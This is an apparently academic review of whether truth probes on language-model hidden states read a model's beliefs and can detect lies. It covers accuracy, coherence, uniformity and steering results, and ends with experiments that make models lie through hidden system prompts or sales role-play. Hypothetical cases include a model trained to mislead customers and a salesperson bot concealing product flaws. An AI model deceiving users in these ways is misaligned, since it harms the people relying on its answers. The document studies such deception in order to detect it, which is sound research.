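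Asking the edited model what to take on a rainy day would be a more informative test than asking it whether umbrellas keep people dry. An edit that only made the word "False" more probable would change the answer about umbrellas, but there is no obvious reason it would change the advice about what to take.

A representation is not a belief just because a model uses it, since models also use representations of grammar. It is harder to say what kind of use would make a representation a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help both a model that aimed to inform people and one that aimed to deceive them, but the two models would give very different answers. How a model uses its beliefs depends on the rest of its algorithm, which researchers do not understand well enough to devise a general test.

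A test for belief should check whether a model's statements depend on a representation, not whether they agree with it. If agreement were required, no model could lie, because any representation it contradicted would not count as a belief. Suppose a developer has trained a model to mislead customers about opening hours. The model represents a shop as shut and says that it is open. If researchers edit the representation from shut to open, the model should now say that the shop is shut. Its answer would contradict the representation both times, but the change would show that the answer depends on it.

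### What the four standards leave out

The standards are harder to meet together than separately. A representation of what most people believe, for example, would be accurate on many questions but could fail on coherence. Suppose Ann believes that the museum is open and that it is free, Ben believes only that it is open, and Carla believes only that it is free. Two of the three believe it is open and two believe it is free, but only Ann believes it is both.

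A representation of one well-informed and consistent expert's opinions would be harder to exclude. It could be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model would use it to predict what the expert writes. It would fail the standard of use only if that standard also required the model to rely on it for other purposes, as it would rely on its own beliefs. We therefore have to depend mainly on the standard of use to identify the model's own beliefs, and it is the hardest of the four to test.

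Herrmann and Levinstein say that their four standards concern both belief and what is helpful to an interpreter. The standards would therefore exclude a representation that worked as a belief inside the model but that nobody could easily measure or interpret. This is sensible for researchers who need something they can study, but the belief condition in the definition of lying depends only on what the speaker believes. If the neighbour thinks the pharmacy is shut when she says it is open, she meets that condition even if no brain scan could reveal her belief. So a representation that meets the four standards is good evidence of belief, but the model might still have beliefs if researchers find no such representation.

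None of the standards covers how beliefs change over time. People's beliefs mostly stay the same from day to day and change in fairly predictable ways when they learn something. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E and nothing more should set her credence in any claim H to her earlier credence in H given E. Herrmann and Levinstein leave out requirements over time because philosophers disagree more about them than about requirements at a single time, and because nobody had yet developed good methods for comparing a model's beliefs at different times. They also see little reason to expect stability during training, when the model itself is changing, but they suggest that some stability within a conversation might be a reasonable requirement.

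Stability helps distinguish a belief from a passing reaction to the wording of a prompt, so it matters even though the definition of lying concerns what a speaker believes at the time she speaks. A standard that omits stability also fails to address Shanahan's point about updating on evidence.

A proposal by Levinstein and Herrmann could be adapted to test whether a model updates its credences. They suggest telling the model that an urn contains six yellow balls and four purple ones, then probing its credence that a ball drawn at random is purple, which should be .4. Researchers could then tell the model that someone has removed one purple ball. The credence should fall to about .33, since three of the remaining nine balls are purple. This would show only whether the model updates on what it reads, which is less than Shanahan asks for.

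### Accounts on which behaviour decides

Many philosophers would attribute beliefs without looking for a representation. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main theories of belief to ask whether AI systems have any. On Robert Stalnaker's dispositional theory, to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the proposition were true. Interpretationists such as Davidson also judge belief by behaviour, much as in Dennett's test. Both theories leave open which internal processes produce the behaviour.

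These theories can still allow for lies. Suppose the neighbour tells the visitor that the pharmacy is open, but drives to the next town when she needs medicine herself. Her behaviour as a whole, including her statement, makes most sense if she believes the pharmacy is shut and wants to mislead him. A chatbot that only answers questions gives us much less behaviour to compare with its statements.

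Other theories are more demanding. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have certain conscious experiences as part of belief, so a system that behaved like a believer but had no experiences would be a borderline case. Representationalists, who may be the majority among philosophers of mind, require certain internal states. In Jerry Fodor's version, these states must be capable of being true or false, have causal powers, and mostly work as everyday psychology says beliefs do.

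Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems meet even Fodor's conditions. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each character is a program built around a language model. The program saves the character's observations in a file as English sentences, retrieves the important ones, and has the model use them to plan the next day. One character, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked what activities they would like.

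On this view, the character's beliefs are the sentences in its file. A probe of hidden states would not be reading those beliefs, which anyone could find by opening the file. The example supports looking for internal representations, but it also shows that hidden states are not the only candidates for beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief do not require internal representations. They look for such representations because the behaviour of language models is so limited. In 2024 they noted that models did no long-term planning and could affect the world only through text. That reason has weakened. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe systems that search the web, write code and send emails, giving researchers more actions to compare with what a model says. According to *Beliefs and Behavior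 in Language Models* (2026), highly capable models now behave coherently enough that we can predict them well by attributing beliefs to them, though early models often did not. The paper grants that a sceptic could accept this and still deny that the models have beliefs.

Friedman and Duede argue that methods for reading a model's internal states need evidence from behaviour in many contexts. Their main objection to the four standards is that a representation could meet all of them without being a belief. It might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls an acceptance, something a person takes for granted for some purpose, whether or not she believes it. For example, a barrister preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent. She reasons from this consistently and acts on it in court, but she may privately think he is guilty.

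Friedman and Duede suggest distinguishing belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately. A belief should respond to the evidence and stay much the same in different contexts, while an acceptance depends on what the person is trying to do. They also raise the possibility that beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones. A probe tested in only one kind of context could miss this.

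The argument draws on examples from neuroscience. Someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would never discover that birds fly. Certain electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers first studied them by applying signals to the whole fish. They didn't realise that prey produce much more localised signals until they watched the fish catch prey. When they then applied localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

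The argument shows that behaviour should guide the search for beliefs, but it does not make probes unnecessary. Researchers could probe a model while varying the evidence and the stakes, although Friedman and Duede say designing suitable data would be a research task in itself. Behaviour can also mislead, because a model that lied with perfect consistency would act just like one that believed what it said. Its hidden states might then be the only evidence that it was lying.

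Because acceptance differs from belief, a probe could also wrongly indicate that a model is lying. Suppose a user asks a model to imagine that the Earth has two moons and explain how the tides would work. The model might keep representing the Earth as having two moons for the rest of the conversation, as a barrister can treat her client as innocent without believing it. If the user later asked how many moons the Earth really has and the model answered "one", a probe that detected acceptance would contradict a sincere answer.

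## How truth directions fare against those standards

Few of the researchers who tested truth directions set out to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, but their results are relevant to all four.

### Accuracy on easy and hard statements

Linear probes do very well on short factual statements. Bürger and colleagues tested probes on Meta's LLaMA3-8B with statements on six topics, each in a plain and a negated version. They trained the probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Logistic regression was right 94.6% of the time on average, the mass-mean probe 92.2% and contrast-consistent search 84.8%.

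These statements may be too easy. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got almost the same results, with a best average accuracy of 82.8% for LLaMA2-7b, compared with 83.0% in the original. But they objected that some of the false sentences were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", because Azaria and Mitchell had made them by swapping in random values. They also objected that other sentences may have concerned facts the model had never encountered. The accuracy standard covers only questions on which a model should have true beliefs, so a probe's errors about obscure companies should not count against it. Nor should its success on absurd sentences count for much.

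Servedio and colleagues tried to fix both faults with perplexity, which is low for text to which the model assigns a high probability. For the sentence "Lyon is a city in France", their method would compute the perplexity of the sentence and of versions with every other country in the data. If the true version was not among those with the lowest perplexity, they would assume that the model had not learned the fact and drop it. Otherwise, they would choose a false version, favouring the more plausible ones. The filter is only a rough guide to what a model has learned, since a model can also assign a high probability to a popular misconception. They built another dataset from answers that models gave to existing questions. They concluded that the earlier findings are partly valid, but that probes still have difficulty with statements that models generate themselves.

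Bürger and colleagues had more success with generated statements. They gave 26 role-playing scenarios to LLaMA3-8B, each in a version with a reason to lie and a version without. In one, an estate agent needs to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about bugs. One of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Their new method, which adjusts for negation, classified 93.8% of these correctly. The mass-mean probe got 90.5%, but logistic regression, which had done best on new topics, got only 79%.

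That is a good result for probes trained only on simple facts, but it covers only half of the replies, because the others were ambiguous or fitted neither category. It is also unclear what the probes detected. In the prompt, the house has termites, so the agent's denial contradicts text the model has just processed. A probe could detect this contradiction even if the model had no belief about any house.

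### Coherence under negation and context

Beliefs should be consistent, so a probe for belief that labels a statement true should label its negation false. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false can differ between affirmative statements, such as "Beijing is in China", and negated ones. A probe trained on both kinds worked on both, but it remained unclear whether a model has one general truth direction or several narrow ones.

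Bürger and colleagues answered that there are two directions, one of them general. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The other, t_P, is sensitive to polarity, which means whether a statement is affirmative or negated. It points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. They approximate a statement's hidden state as

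h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ s t_P.

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

The equation explains how a probe can fail on negation. True affirmative statements lie at μ + (t_G + t_P), so a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly the direction t_G + t_P. True negated statements lie at μ + (t_G − t_P). Measured from the topic's average, the probe's score for them is

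(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If the two vectors are equally long, the score is 0 and the probe cannot tell true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe classifies the true ones as false and the false ones as true. For example, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), a true negated statement scores 1 − 4 = −3 and a false one scores 3. A probe that used t_G alone would give 1 to every true statement and −1 to every false one.

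They estimated the directions by fitting this equation to statements of both polarities on the six topics. True and false statements separated along t_G with an AUROC of .98, where .5 is guessing and 0 means the order is exactly reversed. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" revealed no further direction of much importance. They also found similar pairs of directions in models from Google and Mistral.

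The lengths of the two vectors depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variation in hidden states each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly later Meta model of the same size. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, t_G explained more than t_P. As the equation suggests, a probe trained on plain statements about cities sorted negated statements almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 and correctly in the middle layers.

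Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. This strengthens the case for coherence, because it suggests that later layers have a truth direction that depends less on whether a statement is negated. But it does not fully explain the 2023 failure on negated statements, which occurred in late layers of LLaMA 30b.

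A high AUROC is also weaker evidence of coherence than it looks, because it compares statements across a whole dataset, not each statement with its own negation. Bürger and colleagues found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs between "true" and "false". With a single cut-off, a probe might accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. Their method avoids some of these errors by first estimating whether the statement is negated, but a correction made by the probe does not show that the model makes a similar one.

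Beliefs should also respond to what a speaker has just learned. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth directions do this by placing related sentences before the one they probed. The probes' readings did depend on these sentences. Some dependence is desirable. For example, "the table is empty" should get a lower truth reading when it follows "the cup is on the table". But the readings could also depend on earlier sentences if the model accepts them only for the sake of argument, without believing them.

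### Uniformity across topics and tasks

Researchers usually check uniformity with a cross-dataset test. They train a probe on one dataset, fix its weights, and measure how well it sorts the statements in another. If it does worse there, the reason could be any of the following:

- The model's hidden states contain no information about truth for the new statements, perhaps because the model cannot work out the answers. A fresh probe trained on the new dataset would then fail too.
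- The direction still separates true from false, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Accuracy would fall while the AUROC stayed high.
- The first probe relied on something peculiar to its training data. Training on more varied data should then help.
- The model represents truth along a different direction in the new dataset. A fresh probe would succeed, and no amount of variety in other datasets would give the first probe the right direction.

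Only the last of these counts directly against uniformity. A drop in accuracy alone does not tell us which has happened.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic regression probe on LLaMA2-7b-chat's hidden states, using TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The probe's accuracy was 82.3% on new questions from the same set but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, a gap they later reduced. On those eight, directly asking the model whether each answer was correct was more accurate, at 63.3%.

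They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and tested probes on kinds of task left out of training. Accuracy rose to about 70%. An average of ten examples from each dataset was enough for good performance, so the improvement came from the variety of the data, not the amount. Much of the original drop therefore came from narrow training data. The improvement suggests that the model has some representation of truth shared across tasks, but a probe that is wrong about 30% of the time is a poor basis for concluding that a model is lying.

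Poulis and colleagues looked for where transfer breaks down. Their easiest statements were about one city, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Others negated a fact like this or joined two together. Harder statements required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany, or arithmetic with one to three operations. They tested Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and reported mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

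| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts, layers 4 to 10 | Negated facts | About 0 |
| Sums with one operation | Single, negated and joined facts | .96 |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | .57 |
| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | .82 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below .65 |

Apart from the first row, these figures come from a late layer or from the comparison at that layer. In the second row, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" sorted statements about cities almost perfectly, which is the kind of transfer between subjects that uniformity requires. With counting, a probe trained on two cities did little better than guessing on five. A fresh probe reached .82, which shows that the hidden states contained information the first probe did not capture.

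The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. When the prompt asked whether a three-operation sum was correct, even a probe trained on such sums scored only .59. If the model had not worked out the sum, it had no belief for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' own answers, so they cannot say how often the models failed to work out the sum. They also note that the harder statements are longer, and a probe may be sensitive to length.

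They also found that a small change to the prompt can change the direction a probe finds. For simple facts about cities, the direction found by training on bare statements was nearly perpendicular to the one found by training on statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" A hidden state with 4,096 entries leaves room for many directions that sort the same statements, so this result alone does not show that the model represents truth in two separate ways. When Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from their data, they could still separate true from false statements about cities along another direction, but that direction did not work for other topics.

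But with the question added, probes trained on bare statements about single facts did much worse at some layers, and probes for counting did worse throughout. Poulis and colleagues ruled out the prompts' different final punctuation marks as the cause. The question may make the model evaluate a statement it would otherwise just process, or it may make the model prepare an answer, which the probe then detects.

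Other tests have shown that probes are fragile. As Poulis and colleagues describe it, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests probes on corrupted versions of the original statements. If a probe's reading changes when a sentence's surface form changes but its meaning doesn't, the representation fails on coherence as well as uniformity. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between types of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional truth. The probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* generalized less well to broad sets of general-knowledge questions than to joined sentences.

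*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) belongs, according to Poulis and colleagues, to a separate line of work that looks for directions predicting whether a model's own output is correct. These may differ from the directions that separate true from false statements in text the model reads. For instance, a probe could predict correct answers by detecting that a question was easy, and signs of an easy sum may be quite different from signs of an easy history question. The result matters for a lie detector, which must judge outputs, but it does not show that a model represents the truth of what it reads differently for each task, though the paper's title seems to imply this.

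### Steering and the standard of use

None of these tests shows that a model uses a truth direction. Researchers test for this by steering the model, which means replacing a hidden state h with h + αw, where w is the direction and α sets the size of the change, and then letting the model continue. If its output changes in the expected way, the hidden state's position along that direction affects what the model does.

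Marks and Tegmark gave models a list of statements about Spanish words, each followed by the label "TRUE" or "FALSE" except the last. They shifted the hidden states at the end of the last statement towards truth if it was false and towards falsehood if it was true. The models then tended to label false statements as true and true ones as false. The mass-mean direction had a larger effect than the logistic regression direction, although the two classified statements about equally well. So two probes can be equally accurate while one is much closer to whatever the model uses to label statements.

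The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects the model's output, but it is less clear that the direction plays the role of a belief. Marks and Tegmark found their directions using statements without labels, so the directions were not simply learned from the words "TRUE" and "FALSE". But every statement in the experiment's prompt was followed by a label, so the model may already have been preparing the next label by the end of the last statement. The push may have changed that label without changing anything the model would use for another purpose.

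Reversing the labels in the prompt, so that the examples mark true statements "FALSE" and false ones "TRUE", would help to separate these explanations. Pushing the hidden state towards truth along the direction should then make the model answer "FALSE" if the direction represents its view of the statement, but "TRUE" if the direction only affects which answer word it chooses.

Even then, the model would only be labelling statements. A change in the model's advice, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example, would be better evidence that the direction works as a belief.

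*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four standards to representations of emotion and makes a similar distinction. It accepts that steering shows a representation has effects, but calls this a weak, "role-neutral" form of use. Fear, for example, should change attention, memory and readiness to act together, and a change in one output does not show that. The corresponding role for belief would include drawing inferences from a proposition and acting on it after the topic changes.

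Steering can also have an effect without identifying the concept responsible, as *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) points out. One established safeguard is to check that the intervention leaves the model's other representations unchanged. The paper adds a comparison with a vector for a rival concept, scored on the same outcome. For truth, researchers could steer along a truth direction and then, separately, along a direction for "commonly believed". If both made the model label false statements as true, its answers would not show which of the two properties it had used. Bürger and colleagues left interventions to future work, so their evidence for a general truth direction concerns only decoding.

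### A test of all four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards to the same models and concluded that language models can have belief-like representations, at least on some philosophical accounts of belief.

They used "controlled" linear probes. In work on probing, a control is a task that a probe could solve without detecting the property of interest. The simplest control assigns random labels to the same statements, as Azaria and Mitchell did by shuffling theirs. This guards against memorising, but it doesn't show whether the probe detects truth or common belief.

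Mendozza and Søgaard probed the model's residual stream and the outputs of its individual attention heads. The residual stream is the running total that passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding its results, and it is the hidden state that most truth probes read. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. LLaMA2-7b has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.

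Their results on the four standards were as follows:

- **Accuracy:** large models showed strong sensitivity to truth.
- **Use:** steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour.
- **Coherence:** this was "moderate" across models.
- **Uniformity:** training on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across domains.

They measured coherence with calibrated probes and tests across datasets. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements it scores at .8 are true. Its scores can then be read as probabilities and checked for coherence, for example by testing whether the scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1. But these need not be the model's own probabilities. If a model is certain of 100 statements and wrong about ten, a calibrated probe that cannot distinguish those ten from the rest should score all 100 at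 .9, which corrects the model's overconfidence instead of measuring it.

A representation that is only moderately coherent could still be a belief, since the standard does not require perfect coherence. A lie detector may need more coherence. If a probe classifies both a statement and its negation as true, we could accuse the model of lying whichever one it asserts, because the probe also classifies the other as true.

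Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that probes were more accurate on the outputs of attention heads than on the residual stream. A head's output in LLaMA2-7b has 128 numbers instead of 4,096, so a probe can fit fewer coincidental patterns. But there are many heads to choose from. If 1,024 probes gave independent random answers on 100 true-or-false statements, the best would probably get about 66 right. Researchers therefore have to choose heads on one set of statements and score them on another, as Liu and colleagues did.

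An attention head may also contain information about truth without being where the model keeps its judgement. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tests claims about what attention heads do, though not claims about truth. In the heads it studies, information was readable, the head was necessary, and restoring the head's state repaired the output on the same prompt, but the head's computation did not transfer cleanly to other prompts. The valid tests all used Qwen models, but they are still a reason to test across prompts before saying that a belief is located in a particular head.

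The conclusion about belief also depends on a theory of what belief is. Mendozza and Søgaard say their results align with minimal functionalism, among other accounts. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it affects, whatever it is made of. A minimal version requires only a small part of the role that beliefs play in people, so a state that tracks truth across subjects and affects behaviour may well qualify. Someone who thinks that belief requires conscious experience, or a way of checking claims against the world, could accept all four results and still deny that the models believe anything.

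### Whether the two sides measured the same thing

The favourable results on uniformity and the failures that Poulis and colleagues report mostly answer different questions, though they seem to conflict. Mendozza and Søgaard trained on diverse data and found directions that worked across domains, which bears on whether a general direction exists. Poulis and colleagues mostly trained on one task and tested on another, which shows whether a direction found in a narrow dataset is already the general one, and often it is not. Liu and colleagues found both results in the same model.

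A probe trained on many datasets can succeed even if the model has no single representation of truth. Suppose hidden states have two entries. True statements about cities lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while true sums lie at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). This model represents the two kinds of truth separately, but a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies all four groups correctly because its weights are the sum of the two directions.

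To rule out such a patchwork, researchers test the probe on a kind of statement that was absent from its training. When Bürger and colleagues left out one topic at a time, accuracy stayed near 94%. When Liu and colleagues left out whole kinds of task, accuracy was about 70%. The evidence for a uniform representation is therefore strong for simple factual statements across topics, but weak for tasks that require several steps or a different form of answer.

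The studies also differ in model size. Mendozza and Søgaard found strong sensitivity to truth in large models, whereas Poulis and colleagues tested none above 9 billion parameters and say their findings may not hold for larger ones. A larger model might count the cities correctly and represent the result the same way as a simple fact, in which case some of the failures come from the limited abilities of small models.

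We think the favourable verdict is reasonable if it means only that some models have representations that carry information about truth on many subjects and affect what the models do. The evidence does not yet show that a probe reads what a model believes. Poulis and colleagues define truth as agreement with the correct label, and Mendozza and Søgaard measure accuracy by sensitivity to truth. Neither measure shows whether a probe makes the same mistakes as the model.

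## Why a hidden state and an output can disagree without a lie

Even if a truth probe detects something a model uses, an output that contradicts the probe is not necessarily a lie. The probe and the output are two estimates of the same answer, and they can differ without any deception.

### Kinds of disagreement

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compares two ways of getting a yes-or-no answer from a language model. One is to query the model by reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, and the other is to train a linear probe on its hidden states. In the paper's opening example, "Is Sting a police officer?", the model assigns "yes" a probability of .70 and "no" .20, while the probe gives "yes" a .1 chance of being correct.

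They sorted cases by how much probability the query and the probe each gave to the correct answer, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds. They named three kinds of disagreement that can make a probe more accurate than a query:

- **Confabulation:** the query gives a confident wrong answer, and the probe is uncertain.
- **Heterogeneity:** the query and the probe each do better on different questions.
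- **"Deception":** the query gives a confident wrong answer, and the probe is confidently right.

For example, a confabulating model might answer "yes" to 100 questions about obscure villages, giving "yes" a probability of .9 each time, when "yes" is correct for only 45. A probe that has learned how often such answers are wrong gives "no" a probability of .55 every time. The probe is then right on 55 questions and the output on 45, but neither distinguishes the questions where "yes" is correct from those where "no" is.

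A probe can be more accurate than the output overall but less accurate on some topics. Suppose there are 60 questions about chemistry and 40 about films. The probe gets 90% of the chemistry questions and half of the film questions right, or 74 in total. The output gets half of the chemistry questions and 90% of the film questions right, or 66. When the two disagree about a film, the output is usually right.

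The Sting example falls under "deception". If we count only "yes" and "no", the model gives the correct answer a probability of .20 / .90, or about .22, while the probe gives it .9. But Sting sang in a band called the Police, so a strong association between "Sting" and "police" could explain the model's answer. It is hard to see the answer as an attempt to conceal Sting's occupation.

Liu and colleagues kept the word "deception" only for consistency with earlier work. They consider this kind of disagreement necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. We doubt that it is necessary, because their definition requires the probe to be correct. If a model wrongly believes a museum is shut and says it is open, a probe that read its belief would give the wrong answer with high confidence, and the output would be true. They would class this as a probe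 error, though it could be a lie under the belief definition.

"Cognitive Dissonance" (Liu et al., 2023) tested two fairly small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on questions from web searches, science exams and a set of factual claims written by volunteers and paid workers online. Probing the hidden states was more accurate than querying the model in all six comparisons, by less than one percentage point for GPT-J on the web questions and by more than 20 on the factual claims. In many cases, the paper attributes the probe's advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers rather than a larger share of confident correct answers. Confident contradictions between the probe and the output were rare on the web and science questions. They were more common on the factual claims, but so were cases in which the probe was wrong.

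A weighted average of the query's and the probe's probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six comparisons. For GPT-J on the science questions, accuracy was 84.1% for the query, 88.6% for the probe and 90.5% for the average. If the output only concealed what the probe had found, averaging the two should not have improved accuracy.

Some of the probe's advantage also came from its training examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the probe on the original model for two of the three datasets. Their figures may not apply to later models, and they used only one prompt format per experiment. But the result shows that a probe that is more accurate than the model's answers need not have uncovered something the model was hiding.

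### A disagreement at .55 against .45

Suppose we ask a model whether a town has a railway station. The output gives "yes" a probability of .55, so the model says yes. The probe gives "yes" a probability of .45, so we would normally classify that answer as false. If we counted every contradiction as a lie, we would count this one, even though both probabilities are close to .5 and the model may simply be unsure.

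A tiny change to the probe would remove the contradiction. A linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), so a reading of .45 means that w·h + b is ln(.45/.55), or about −.20. Adding slightly more than .20 to the bias b would move the reading above .5. For a reading of .05, the sum would be about −2.94, and the change would have to be nearly 15 times as large. To suit sentences that the model had generated, Azaria and Mitchell had to move their cut-off much further than the .45 reading would require.

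The reading would be weak evidence even if it were the model's credence, which the probe's training does not guarantee. Someone who is 45% confident that there is a station has almost no view either way, so if she says there is one, she does not meet the traditional condition that a liar believes her statement is false. She would barely meet the weaker condition that a liar thinks her statement is probably false. But the accusation would then rest on the difference between .45 and .5, which is smaller than the error we should expect from most probes.

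Disagreements like this would also be common. If a model had no view on 200 questions, and the output and the probe each varied independently between .4 and .6, they would fall on opposite sides of .5 about 100 times. Someone who counted each disagreement as a lie would report about 100 lies, although the model had no belief to contradict. Liu and colleagues' scheme would count all of these cases as agreement, because both estimates lie between one third and two thirds. Requiring both the output and the probe to be confident would therefore remove false alarms caused by uncertainty, but not a case like Sting's.

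### Where an instructed falsehood comes from

A model is more likely to be lying if someone has instructed it to lie. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, studied this case in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, a Meta chatbot with 70 billion parameters. They used only the Azaria and Mitchell statements that a much smaller version of the model classified correctly and confidently, so that wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance.

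Campbell and colleagues used a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before a conversation, to tell the model to lie or be honest. The user then asked whether a statement was true. The researchers also wrote the start of the reply, such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next word would be "True" or "False". With the best prompts, the model was right more than 95% of the time when told to be honest, and often less than 5% of the time when told to lie.

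A model answering at random would be right about half the time. Campbell and colleagues argue that to be wrong so consistently, the model must first estimate whether the statement is true and then reverse the answer. Consistent errors therefore show more than a probe's accuracy does, because the model itself has to use the information. They don't show that the information is about truth rather than what people accept, since the two coincide on these statements.

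They trained a probe on each attention head's output under an honest prompt and tested it under a lying prompt to find where the reversal happens. Many probes from the early and middle layers still worked, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, accuracy fell as low as 10%, and the directions found under the two prompts were nearly opposite.

They then used activation patching, which means recording values inside the model during one run and inserting them into another. When they inserted values from the honest run into layers 19 to 23 of the lying run, accuracy rose from 2% to 63%. Patching only 46 attention heads in those layers, or 0.9% of the model's heads, raised it to 83% on scientific facts. Patching the same heads restored nearly all of the correct answers with one other lying prompt. But with the original prompt, it raised accuracy on statements about inventions only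 from 20% to 40%, compared with 81% for the honest model.

Differences between layers complicate inferring a lie from a contradiction. A truth probe may contradict the model's false answer in an early layer but agree with it in a later one, so a researcher who read only the later layer could miss the lie. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the representation that flips may encode truth, an intention, or the word the model is about to output. If it encodes the word, the later probes did not measure a belief.

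Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, set out to separate lying from hallucination, the usual term for a model's unintended falsehoods. They define the two rates as

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent),

where "lying intent" means that the prompt tells the model to lie or gives it an incentive to do so. Suppose a model names Australia's capital correctly 95% of the time, but only 4% of the time when told to lie. Its hallucination rate is .05 and its lying rate .96. The definition makes sense only for questions the model can answer. If it were right 10% of the time normally and 5% when told to lie, its lying rate would be .95, but nearly all of those wrong answers would have been wrong anyway.

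Huan and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They applied the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. When told to lie about Australia's capital, the model already favoured wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. The researchers disrupted the lies by setting parts of the model to zero at these tokens, but did not find the same dependence on them when the model answered truthfully.

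One experiment used questions that the model rarely got wrong by accident but nearly always got wrong when told to lie. Setting 12 of its 1,024 attention heads to zero, chosen because the lies depended on them, reduced the lying rate to the hallucination rate. This is good evidence that the wrong answers came from following the instruction, because removing a small part of the model restored the right answers.

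Huan and colleagues found that truths, hallucinations and lies also differed in the hidden states, with hallucinations closer to truths. This is weaker evidence of a distinct state of lying because only the lies came from prompts that asked for a lie, so the separation may partly reflect the prompt. Comparing lies with correct answers given despite an instruction to lie would help separate the effect of lying from the effect of the prompt.

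### What obedience leaves open

The experiments show that a model can have the right answer available and still output a wrong one because of an instruction. If the model gives the right answer when asked to answer honestly, that is also some evidence of what it believes, separate from any probe. This evidence does not settle whether the wrong answer is a lie.

When a user types "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and the model replies "Sydney", a truth probe may classify the reply as false. But it is doubtful that the model has asserted that Sydney is the capital, because the only person reading the answer is the one who asked for a false one. Similarly, someone who writes a multiple-choice quiz has to know the right answers to supply wrong ones, but she deceives nobody because everyone understands that most of the options are false.

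Campbell and colleagues' set-up is closer to lying because the instruction is in the system prompt, which a real user might not see. The experiment had no such user, but the same set-up could deceive one.

One of their "lying" prompts tells the model to output "True" if a statement is false and "False" if it is true. This is a code rather than a request for a falsehood, and a model that used it correctly would be reporting the truth to anyone who knew the code. In the patching tests, the model mostly failed to follow this instruction and got more than 80% of the scientific facts right in the ordinary sense. If it had followed the instruction, a researcher who compared each "True" or "False" with a probe would have found a contradiction every time.

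These experiments also don't show that a model would use the same mechanism to lie without being asked. Huan and colleagues partly tested this by having a model play a salesperson with a flawed product. Steering the model along directions found with instructed lies generally gave a better combination of honesty and sales. This suggests some overlap between instructed falsehoods and those that a sales target encourages. But the result is based on ratings of the conversations, so it is weak evidence about what the model believed.

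### Personas that reject facts

A model can also give false answers because of the role it is playing. A user may ask it to play a conspiracy theorist without asking it to lie, and that character would say that the Moon landing was staged. If a truth probe's result contradicts that answer, we have to ask whether the probe is measuring the model's belief or the character's.

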